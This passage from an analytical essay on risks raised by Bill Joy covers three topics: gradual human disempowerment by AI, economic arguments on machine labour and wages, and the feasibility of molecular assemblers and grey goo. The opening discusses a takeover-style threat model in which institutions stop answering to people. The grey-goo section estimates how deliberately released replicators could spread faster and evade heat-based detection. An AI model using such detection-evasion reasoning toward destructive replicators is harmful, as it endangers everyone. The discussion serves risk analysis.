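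The deliberate controls weaken as well. People still vote, but machines increasingly supply the information they vote on and write the policies they choose between. Consumer spending by people is a shrinking share of the economy, so firms pay less attention to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, which until now has needed human minds to create it and pass it on. Losses in one area make the others worse. For example, firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the government, which can then write rules that suit automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent because by the time most people object, they have little left to bargain with.

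*Gradual Disempowerment* and the passage Joy quoted from Kaczynski both describe a drift into dependence without a seizure of power. Kaczynski's concern is that people would be unable to switch the machines off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the danger is that institutions no longer have a reason to do what people want, which could happen even if people were able to switch the machines off. This is closer to Kaczynski's second case, in which an elite no longer needs ordinary workers. But the argument Kulveit and colleagues make doesn't depend on an elite staying in charge, because competition would push owners and officials to hand over their own decisions to machines too.

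Some historical evidence supports the central step. Political scientists have found that governments living on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, though they disagree about how much the oil is to blame. Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government saved much of the money for the public. This suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least if they were strong before the need went away.

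Pensioners are another problem for the theory. Most have no labour to withhold, yet in rich democracies they receive a large share of public spending because they vote. But they may be a misleading example, because wages pay for most of their pensions, and the workers around them include their children and expect to retire one day too. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when hardly any of them work.

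Job figures are a poor measure of how much control people keep over important decisions. A country could have full employment while machines make every important decision, and voters could keep firm control of their government despite mass unemployment. The programming study gives a small example of how losing jobs and losing control are connected. People who review AI-written code slow its release, but they can also catch mistakes and refuse bad changes. A firm that automates the review releases software faster but loses that check, even if every program works as intended.

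### The economists' reply

Many economists doubt that the need for human labour would ever lapse. Their argument is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why two countries gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. It applies to machines as well. Suppose that a machine and a person can each write reports or cook meals:

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up to cook one meal |
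|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both cooking and writing reports. But it could write ten reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, whereas a person could write only one in the time he or she takes to cook a meal. If ten people each spend an hour cooking, they free an hour of machine time. The world loses their ten reports and gains a hundred, with the same number of meals. The machine's owner might give the cooks five reports for each meal. The owner then gives up half as many reports as if the machine had cooked, and each cook gets five reports for an hour in which he or she could have written one.

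Making the machine a thousand times better at both jobs would not change this, as long as there were too few machines to do everything. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that computing power will always be limited, so its owners will put it to its best uses and leave other work to people, perhaps at good wages.

Comparative advantage implies that people will have something to sell, but it doesn't set a minimum price. In the example, the machine cooks a meal in a tenth of an hour, so nobody will pay a cook more per meal than that much machine time costs. If machine time rents for $200 an hour, a cook can earn up to $20 a meal. If the rent falls to $2, the most a cook can earn is 20 cents.

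Today's hardware is cheap by this standard. A $35,000 B200 chip that lasts five years costs about 80 cents an hour, plus about 10 cents for electricity. No existing software lets one such chip do everything a person can do. If such software existed and chips were plentiful, running one would cost about a dollar an hour, including cooling and a building, and a person competing with it could not charge much more than that.

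A low wage need not mean poverty, because cheap machines also make goods cheap. A cook earning 20 cents an hour could still buy an hour of anyone else's cooking. The ingredients would be harder to afford, because food takes land and energy, which machines also need.

Suppose that each machine stands on one plot of land covered with solar panels, and that growing one person's food takes half a plot. Investors keep adding machines until a machine earns little more than the rent of its plot. A person's labour is worth at most a tenth of a machine's, so even someone who worked day and night like the machine would earn at most about a tenth of a plot's rent, and would need five times that to eat. Trade still benefits both sides, as Ricardo said, but the person cannot live on what it pays. Matthew Barnett (2025) of Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence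 level*. Smith also recognised the danger and suggested that governments could limit the energy that data centres take.

Machines displaced American horses in a similar way. The country had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but a tractor did the work for less than it cost to keep them.

In principle, people could ignore the machines and keep trading with one another at today's wages, but only if they still had land and energy. Someone who owned half a plot could eat without working. Tenants with only their labour to sell would need the tax-funded pensions that Moravec was counting on, which depend on a government that still answers to people whose work it no longer needs.

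## Can machines that build with single molecules be made?

The second argument in Joy's essay, the construction route, depends on assemblers, and nobody has yet made even a gear by mechanosynthesis. But the basic step is no longer only a calculation. Since 2025 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has reported pressing molecules against chosen spots on a surface to remove hydrogen and silicon atoms and to add carbon atoms. Its largest pattern contains 18 carbon atoms, whereas the replicator Drexler described in 1986 would contain a billion atoms.

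### From gas to gears

Drexler first imagined assemblers as free-standing machines. He later proposed a benchtop factory in which fixed arms would handle small reactive molecules. According to Open Philanthropy, which interviewed him for a study of the risks, he considers the popular phrase "atom by atom" an inaccurate description of this proposal.

The best-studied version would make diamondoid parts. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, from a group that Freitas and Merkle started in 2000, describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

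1. The factory takes in a simple gas such as acetylene and attaches a fragment of each molecule to the tip of a tool.
2. An arm moves the tool to a chosen site on an unfinished part.
3. The arm presses until the fragment bonds to the part, then pulls back. The fragment stays behind if its bond to the tool breaks first.
4. The tool collects another fragment, and the cycle repeats until the part, perhaps a bearing or a gear, is complete.
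5. Other arms fit the parts together into components such as motors, and join those into larger ones, until the product is big enough to see.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler described each arm as performing more than a million operations a second with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres. The factory would make a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and a set of factories could double its equipment in the same time.

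A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At the rate given above, if each operation adds one atom, an arm adds ten billion atoms in 10,000 seconds, so the factory needs 5 × 10¹⁵ arms to build a kilogram in that time. If the factory itself weighs one kilogram, each arm, together with its share of the conveyors, computers and casing, can contain no more than ten billion atoms.

Stiffness matters because heat makes every part of a machine tremble. The tip of an arm with stiffness s strays sideways from its intended position by a typical distance of

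x = √(kT/s)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, x is 0.02 nanometres. Such an arm would miss by more than 0.1 nanometres about once in a million tries. Doubling the stiffness reduces this to about four in a trillion. That is a strong reason to build in diamond and not in protein, which is soft. Cooling also helps, and at 4 degrees above absolute zero the tremble is about nine times smaller.

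The tools need a vacuum because they have to be very reactive, and a reactive tool bonds to whatever touches it first. Gas molecules in ordinary air hit each atom-sized patch of a surface a few hundred million times a second, compared with once every few hours in a good laboratory vacuum.

Even tiny error rates matter because the parts contain so many atoms. If an arm misplaced one atom in a million, a machine of a billion atoms would have about 1,000 faults. At one in 100 billion, the rate some cells achieve when they copy DNA, 99 machines in 100 would have none. A kilogram of product would still contain hundreds of trillions of misplaced atoms, so designers would need spare parts and a way to bypass broken ones.

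### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering C₆₀, a football-shaped molecule of carbon. In Scientific American in September 2001, he gave two reasons why assemblers could not work.

Smalley's first objection was that the assembler's fingers would be too fat. In a chemical reaction, he wrote, between five and fifteen atoms near the site move at once, in a space about a nanometre wide. An assembler would have to hold every one of them to control the reaction, but its fingers would also be made of atoms, and there would not be room for enough fingers. His second objection was that the fingers would be too sticky. An atom that bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried might not come off.

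Freitas and Merkle quote Smalley's conclusion that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world", and point out that both of his objections are to mechanosynthesis. He gave no separate reason why a machine could not copy itself, and bacteria do so constantly.

Drexler replied with open letters in 2003. In Drexler and Smalley's *Drexler Smalley Debate*, he complains that Smalley attacked a straw man, because assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need such fingers. An enzyme has a pocket that fits a particular molecule and holds it against a reactive group. The molecule's own bonds hold most of its atoms in place, so the enzyme only has to control how the molecule and the group meet. Enzymes also release their products, which life depends on.

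In his final reply, published in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. According to Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, which takes Drexler's side, he then argued that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that relied on them could make only "the meat and bone of biology", not steel or silicon chips. Smalley also wrote that pushing two molecules together would no more make them react as desired than pushing a boy and a girl together would make them fall in love.

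Smalley's claim about water was wrong. Chemists had reported in 1984 that a fat-digesting enzyme from pigs still worked at 100 °C in an organic solvent with only a trace of water. In any case, Drexler had cited enzymes as evidence that molecules can guide reactions, and his factory would not contain them. In June 2004 he wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would endorse the argument about water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. This is Drexler's own account, and chemists who agreed with the argument may not have bothered to write to him.

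Smalley's narrower point about materials was reasonable, because proteins that work in water are a poor starting point for making steel. But the limits of enzymes are not fixed. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at the California Institute of Technology evolved an enzyme that bonds carbon to silicon, which no known organism does. Smalley's comparison with love was a claim about what happens when somebody pushes two molecules together, which hardly anyone had tried by 2003.

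### The reviewers ask for experiments

The US National Research Council, which advises the American government, considered the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the country's nanotechnology programme that Congress requested. About four pages dealt with atomically precise manufacturing. The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, according to Open Philanthropy, but would not rely on them. It concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

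The committee knew of no experiments that could support a prediction, and it recommended funding some. It also thought that self-assembly, in which molecules in a flask arrange themselves, would suit simple materials but probably not complicated products, because each extra part adds a chance of error. The committee's verdict was fair, since nobody had refuted or tested the proposal. Two years earlier, Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive and had seen no evidence that such machines were possible, but it had looked at very little of the literature.

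Open Philanthropy talked to five specialists nearly a decade after the American review. Most found some form of the technology plausible in principle, though two of the five, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, already advocated it. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. The physicist Richard Jones doubted that soft biological machines could ever build hard ones.

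### Moving atoms one at a time

Physicists had been moving single atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler of IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. It took him most of a day. Xenon forms hardly any chemical bonds, so the atoms he slid across the cold nickel stayed loose and would have drifted apart if the metal had warmed up.

In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University made the first clear advance in moving strongly bonded atoms. They used an atomic force microscope, which detects a surface by force rather than electric current. They pressed its tip gently against a silicon crystal until one chosen atom came out, and they could also put an atom into the hole. They applied no voltage, so force alone broke and made the bonds. In 2008, researchers in Osaka wrote "Si" at room temperature by swapping about a dozen silicon atoms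 into a layer of tin. This took about an hour and a half, or roughly seven minutes per atom.

Hydrogen lithography is much faster. A silicon surface coated with hydrogen is fairly inert, but electrons from a microscope tip can knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. At typical settings, the tip clears about 10 nanometres of line a second, or a few dozen atoms. When researchers then let in a gas such as phosphine, its molecules stick to the exposed, reactive silicon. In 2012 an Australian group used this method to build a transistor around a single phosphorus atom.

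But the tip only prepares the site, where molecules from a gas then attach. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and that the method has placed only a few elements precisely, including phosphorus and arsenic.

Moriarty led the first well-funded attempt at Drexler's kind of chemistry. In 2007, Freitas and Merkle finished calculating 65 reaction sequences that could use nine tools to build diamond and the tools themselves. Moriarty's group received about $3 million from 2008 to 2013, largely from a British research council, to test some of these sequences. The funding ended without a demonstration of diamond mechanosynthesis, though the group did flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by force alone. It also spent much effort on a more basic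 problem. The arrangement of the last few atoms on a microscope's tip was unknown, which made reactions hard to predict.

### Placing carbon

CBN Nano Technologies belongs to the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports and bought the firm in 2017. The firm was then called Nanofactory Corporation, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on the website of one of its scientists. For years it filed patents instead of publishing results. Its first experimental paper came out in August 2025, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the papers that followed.

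The company avoided Moriarty's problem by swapping the tip and the surface. Barrera and colleagues etched a silicon pyramid a fifth of a millimetre tall and heated it to 1,200 °C, which left a flat, clean crystal terrace tens of nanometres across at the top. This terrace is the workpiece. A silicon wafer opposite it has tool molecules scattered over its surface, each standing on three short legs. When the pyramid passes over a molecule, current flowing through the molecule produces an image of the atoms on the terrace. The researchers can therefore see the site before working on it and check the result with a second molecule.

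A germanium atom at the top of the tool molecule holds two carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a cap. A voltage removes the cap and leaves a very reactive end. The researchers line this end up with a hydrogen atom on the terrace, switch the voltage off, and bring the two sides together. If another scan of the site shows no change, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper. In 27 of 28 trials, the molecule removed a single hydrogen atom.

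In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to add carbon atoms in pairs. They first removed two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, leaving two free bonds on the silicon. When they pressed the tool against this site and pulled back, the carbon pair broke off the germanium and bridged the two bonds. Each tool works only once, so they used a fresh molecule for each pair. They placed nine pairs in an X to make the 18-atom pattern. They also pressed new pairs onto old ones to make chains of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before.

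*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's work on bare silicon, where results were much less predictable. Only about half the attempts added carbon, and many of the others removed a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the reactive end more tightly, and the new tool removed silicon every time.

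| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Add a carbon pair to a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Add a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the two pairs to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

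The researchers did nearly all of this at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, but they did 100 of the 163 silicon removals at 77 degrees above it, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

These experiments answer most of Smalley's objections about fingers. One reactive end was enough to carry out the reaction while the crystal held the other atoms in place, and the tool released its carbon. The researchers moved the tool only straight in and out, which is very close to the simple pushing that Smalley thought could not work. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary, describes the papers as the beginning of an experimental answer to the dispute, and that seems right.

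Smalley did identify real difficulties, however. The atoms around the site strongly affect the result. The same tool added carbon 54 per cent of the time on bare silicon and 93 per cent on a prepared site. Stickiness also constrains every design. The tool releases its carbon only because one bond happens to break before another, and changing a single atom turns a tool that adds material into one that removes it. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two competing bonds differ in strength by about 1 per cent. Their calculation slightly favoured the carbon staying on the tool, but in practice it nearly always came off. The case for diamond mechanosynthesis rests largely on similar calculations, so experimenters will have to check each new reaction.

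The results also need independent confirmation, since no outside laboratory has yet reported repeating the experiments. The company released all the papers as preprints, before they had passed peer review. It holds patents on the work, hopes to sell the technology and keeps the underlying data private. The researchers never see a carbon pair directly as two atoms, but infer it from the image, from simulations and from the way the tool's own picture changes. The evidence is detailed, and the different checks agree.

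Even if every result is correct, the error rates are far too high for machinery. Two four-atom chains side by side take four placements, and at the reported rates all four succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 93 per cent, a hundred placements would all succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Removing silicon worked all 163 times, but that record is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent. Mistakes are sometimes reversible, and Blue and colleagues once picked off a stray silicon atom left behind by an earlier step, but a factory would have to find and correct billions of errors.

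The company has also done only part of the factory's first task. It has made short carbon chains lying on silicon, but no diamond. It has not made a moving part, joined two parts together or used its tools to make another tool. Chemists make the tool molecules in ordinary glassware. Hackaday's enthusiastic report, *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026), acknowledges that this is not yet a molecular assembler.

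### How long would a microgram take?

A microgram of diamond, a speck about as wide as a human hair, contains 5 × 10¹⁶ carbon atoms. A single tip placing a million atoms a second, Drexler's rate, would take about 1,600 years to build it, and a tip placing one atom a second would take 1.6 billion years.

The company's papers don't report a speed, but ten minutes per carbon pair is a plausible guess, since the researchers scan the site after every approach. At that pace the speck would take about 480 billion years, or 35 times the age of the universe. Automation would help, but a single tip would still be far too slow even if it ran without stopping. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that manipulates single molecules. Whether AI could speed up the whole project is a separate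 question.

Smalley had made a similar calculation in 2001. He assumed a single assembler could place a billion atoms a second and found that it would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Drexler's factory avoids this delay by using vast numbers of arms. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, 580,000 arms could make a microgram in a day.

Somebody would have to make those arms. Manufacturers can print microscope tips in bulk, and around 2000 IBM built an array of 1,024 for storing data, but each tip was thousands of times too big to move at the speed Drexler proposes or to fit into his factory. He proposes that the first arms build more arms. Making useful amounts of product therefore seems to require machinery that can make most of its own parts, though an arm bolted inside a factory could do this without being able to work outside it.

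### What biology can already build

Living cells build with single molecules, and researchers have learned to use the same materials. In DNA origami, short strands stick to chosen places on a strand about 7,000 units long and pull those places together, folding the long strand into a planned shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) lists boxes, gears and rotors among the results. Some structures change shape when the acidity changes or when a certain molecule binds to them, which might let them release a drug only where a patient needs it.

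A small batch contains about 10¹² copies, which together weigh several micrograms. The batch takes hours rather than centuries to make because all the copies fold at the same time and no arm has to visit each one.

The precision is much coarser than Drexler proposed. Shvydun and colleagues call it atomic, which overstates it. The DNA has a known sequence, but a flat piece of origami has about 200 places to attach other molecules in 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, or one every six or seven nanometres. DNA also bends and shakes in water.

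Proteins offer finer control, because a folded protein can hold a few atoms in exactly the right places for a reaction. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. His group and others now use AI models to propose chains of amino acids that should fold into a requested shape. In 2022 his group made protein rings that fit around protein axles. Only heat turns the rings, and it turns them backwards as often as forwards. In 2025 the group reported designing enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps, though far more slowly than the best natural enzymes.

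Chemists have made molecular motors that turn in one direction. Ben Feringa's group in the Netherlands built the first one driven by light in 1999, and some later versions can turn millions of times a second. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a crude artificial ribosome. A ring travels along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids in the order it meets them, and joins them. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, whereas a natural ribosome adds 15 or more a second. The chemists also had to put the amino acids on the track in the right order first, so they could not give the same machine new instructions.

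Some atomically precise structures can be made without a machine to assemble them. Technology Networks' *Scientists Create Atomically Precise Molecular Chains to Power Next Generation Tech* describes ribbons a few atoms wide that formed when researchers heated two kinds of molecule on gold. The molecules lost bromine atoms and linked together. Heating molecules this way is good for making electronic materials, but it produces chains, and a motor or a robot arm needs many different parts in particular places.

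None of these methods has yet produced a stiff, diamond-like machine part from a design. Most DNA and protein structures work best in water at moderate temperatures, but the tools for diamond mechanosynthesis would react with water immediately. Drexler thinks that soft machines could build slightly stiffer ones, which could build stiffer ones still, until the work could move into a vacuum. Jones also thought the biological route was more promising, but he doubted that it would lead to diamond. Moriarty preferred microscope tips. So far, only the tips can place a chosen atom at a chosen point on a crystal, but a tip makes one copy at a time, whereas reactions in a flask can make trillions.

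### Joy's twenty years

Joy thought in 2000 that a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen. The company first reported removing a hydrogen atom by this method five years after that period ended, and this is a very early step towards an assembler. Joy's physicist friends had told him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. They were right that it would not work soon, but whether it can work at all is still an open question.

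Other forecasts from the period look little better. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help overcome poverty and disease. The Nanofactory Collaboration hoped for diamondoid medical robots, perhaps in the same decade. Nobody has yet made even one part for such a robot, though more than three years of the decade remain.

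Joy's excuse, which Drexler has also offered, is that hardly anyone tried to build such machines. By 2015 the US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement over feasibility had held the work back. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science was hard.

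The Canadian results support Jones's side of this argument but do not settle it. The company has pursued the goal for years with a large staff, and its paper on removing hydrogen lists 60 authors. Even so, it took eight years from its purchase in 2017 to publish that result. Molecular electronics also never made the fortunes that Joy had expected to fund such work.

Drexler's 1986 forecast runs until 2036. To get from 18 carbon atoms to the billion atoms in his replicator by then, the largest structure anyone can build would have to double in size about every five months for ten years, and its parts would also have to work.

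## Could self-copying machines consume the living world?

Grey goo, the runaway spread of artificial replicators, would not violate any known law of physics. In 2000 Robert Freitas first estimated in detail how fast it could happen. He concluded that waste heat would limit the machines' speed enough for people to notice and stop them. The heat limit is real, but he overestimated how much time it would allow. A better reason to doubt that grey goo would happen by accident is that factories have no use for machines that can live in the wild. Somebody could still build such machines on purpose. Since 2024 many biologists have also worried about mirror bacteria, a living counterpart.

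### The warning of 1986

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined two kinds of artificial organism. "Plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could blow about like pollen, multiply quickly and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". They might be too small and spread too fast for anyone to stop, at least without preparation. Drexler pointed out that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

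The machines need not be grey or sticky. Drexler chose the name "grey goo" to stress that replicators could defeat every living thing and still be less inspiring than crabgrass. His warning takes up only a few lines, and he didn't calculate what the machines would consume, how they would travel or where their heat would go.

Freitas (2000) supplied those calculations within weeks of Joy's essay, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* ("ecophagy" means eating the environment). He worked for Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers, so he had some interest in a reassuring answer. But he published his assumptions and equations, so anyone can check them.

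### Two hours, on paper

Freitas began with unlimited growth. If M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the time in which machines can build their own mass, then after a time t their total mass is

M = M₀e^(t/τ)

His first machine has about 70 million atoms, enough for two of Drexler's robot arms and a simple computer, and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Arms that place a million atoms a second could copy it in roughly 100 seconds, so τ is 100 seconds. He put the carbon in all living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or 23 per cent of a total biomass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. The machines would consist mainly of carbon, so he assumed that they could reach 23 per cent of the biomass, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Solving for t gives

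t = τ ln(M/M₀) = 100 × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 7,600 seconds

This is just over two hours. The formula assumes that every new part starts work as soon as it is in place. If each copy has to be complete before it can build anything, the population doubles every 100 seconds, and the 109 doublings take about three hours.

Arms moving a hundred times faster could in principle copy the machine in one second and finish the job in 76 seconds. Freitas thought this was probably impossible, because faster arms give off much more heat, and errors become more common as machines get hotter. A force sensor in one of Drexler's designs would give a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature and 16 per cent of the time at 1,000 kelvin.

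The two-hour figure is also unrealistic because it assumes that every machine always has food within reach.

### Distance and sulphur

A machine in the middle of a growing patch is soon surrounded by other machines. Only those at the edge can still find food, and the edge grows much more slowly than the patch. Freitas and Merkle explain that the number of machines on a surface therefore stops growing exponentially after a few generations and grows with the square of time. Machines that could only crawl, at a centimetre a second, would need more than 60 years to get halfway round the world, however quickly they copied themselves.

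Wind would carry the machines faster. Freitas took the average wind speed, 10 metres a second, as about the limit for machines this small, whether they drifted or flew. From a single starting point, they would need about a month to reach the whole planet. The time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of starting points, so it would be about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points and 40 minutes from a million. An escape from one laboratory would take weeks to become global, but an attacker with enough aircraft could avoid most of that delay.

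The machines would also need the right elements. Freitas looked at three published designs for diamondoid parts (a pump, a gear and a motion controller) and found that sulphur made up 3.7 to 8 per cent of their weight. The human body, which he used as a stand-in for living things in general, is only about 0.2 per cent sulphur. A machine would have to process far more material to collect enough sulphur, so copying could take 19 to 41 times as long. At the slow end, a two-hour copying time would become three and a half days.

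Sulphur might also limit the machines' total mass. If they needed as much sulphur as these designs do, they would use up all of it in the biomass at between a tenth and a quarter of the mass Freitas allowed them. But soil and rock contain more sulphur, and an engineer could design parts that need less.

Replicators that consumed biomass slowly would face a different obstacle, the regrowth of plants. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass a year to outpace it.

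### Where the heat goes

Drexler estimated that making a kilogram of product by ordinary chemical steps releases about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. Freitas therefore calculated how much extra heat the Earth could get rid of.

By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a surface at temperature T radiates εσT⁴ watts. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect black one. Freitas set ε at 0.97. The Earth's surface has an area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it radiates about 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. When the temperature is steady, the heat going out equals the heat coming in, and the machines can add

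P = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

Without the machines, the calculated temperature is 281 kelvin, or 8 °C, while the real average is about 15 °C. Freitas left out both the greenhouse gases that trap heat and the clouds and ice that reflect sunlight, so his temperatures are only rough. At 285 kelvin, a warming of 4 °C, the machines can release about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times the power humanity uses. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, they can release 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts.

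Dividing the heat of the last copying cycle, in which the machines double for the final time, by P gives the shortest time that cycle can take. These are some of Freitas's results, with the seconds converted:

| Average surface temperature | 0.1 megajoules per kg | 10 megajoules per kg | 100 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 14 hours | 8 weeks | 19 months |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
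| 373 K (100 °C) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The column for 0.1 megajoules describes machines that waste almost no energy. Drexler thought such machines were possible in theory, but nobody has a design for one. The bottom row is the boiling point of water, which is hot enough to cook the living matter the machines would consume.

Freitas's summary gives about 20 months for a warming of 4 °C, which he considered close to the smallest that climate scientists could detect immediately. Elsewhere he gives about seven months at 300 kelvin. The two figures are not comparable, because the first counts only the last copying cycle, while the second adds up successive cycles. Once the machines reach the heat limit, they can add only a fixed mass each second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. At 300 kelvin, the last cycle takes four months, the one before it two, and so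 on, for a total of nearly eight months, which he rounds to "about seven". Counted the same way, the 4 °C case would take more than three years.

Freitas makes a more serious error in the opposite direction. Four months at 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts is about 5 × 10²³ joules, but he puts the chemical energy in all living things at only about 10²³ joules. Machines that live on biomass cannot release five times the energy it contains, and the equation already includes sunlight. He seems to have applied 100 megajoules to every kilogram of biomass, whereas Drexler's estimate is for each kilogram of finished machine. With 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines, the total is 1.2 × 10²³ joules over all the copying cycles. The Earth could radiate that in 27 days at 300 kelvin, or in about four and a half months with a warming of 4 °C.

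The total is still slightly more than living things contain, so machines this wasteful would run out of fuel before they finished. Freitas also said that the conversion might never be complete.

His figure for biomass now looks too high as well. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of what Freitas assumed. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses the same estimate and attributes about 450 billion tonnes of it to plants. Halving the carbon hardly affects the two-hour calculation, because it saves only one doubling, but it halves the times set by heat, from 27 days to about two weeks and from four and a half months to about ten weeks.

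### Dust that runs on sunlight

The heat limit would not apply to machines powered by sunlight, since the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Freitas considered airborne machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which they could take from the air. He thought they would be very difficult to build but possible in theory.

Ultraviolet light would soon break the bonds in such a small machine, so it would need a thick shield of graphite. The smallest machine that could survive long enough to keep the population growing would have a radius of 275 nanometres, with a working core that took up about 1 per cent of its volume. It could copy itself in about 46 minutes. If growth started from one machine and spreading took no time, the dust would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days. After two days, the machines' shadows added together would equal the area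 of the Earth, but more than a third of the light would still get through because some machines would shade others. Growth would then slow because the machines would compete for the same light.

Instruments that measure sunlight could detect the 1 per cent dimming, which would leave three and a half hours. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors could detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass. That would add only about ten and a half hours, because the population would take that long to multiply a millionfold and reach the 1 per cent mark.

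He also considered machines that would grow on the seabed, using the carbon in methane deposits, and solar-powered machines made from rock. The rock machines would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things.

### Finney's objections

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would reveal every kind of grey goo early enough for a defence to succeed. Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, disagreed in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), a message to a mailing list for futurists. He thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to the debate but thought they did not support his conclusion.

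Finney mocked the 20-month scenario, in which the machines grow slowly to avoid notice, arguing that people would see that New York was gone long before the global temperature revealed the machines. This objection does little to weaken Freitas's argument, because it means people would have even more warning than Freitas assumed.

His objection about efficiency is much stronger. The time available is proportional to the heat released per kilogram, and 100 megajoules is Drexler's figure for processes in which nobody has tried to save energy, as an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would. At 10 megajoules, the seven months shrink to about three weeks. If the heat is counted only for finished machines, they shrink to less than three days.

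Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He argued that machines could save that much energy only by working slowly, and that early ones would be less efficient than living cells, which have had billions of years to improve. He knew of no evidence that a system could be both efficient and fast.

Bacteria growing on sugar with plenty of air turn roughly two kilograms of it into one kilogram of dry cells. The sugar contains about 32 megajoules and the cells about 20, so the bacteria give off about 12 megajoules per kilogram of cells. The fastest species double in 15 to 20 minutes. Finney's figure is therefore close to what life already achieves. Building diamond probably takes more energy than building another cell, which gives Bradbury's argument some support, but Freitas cannot count on having months.

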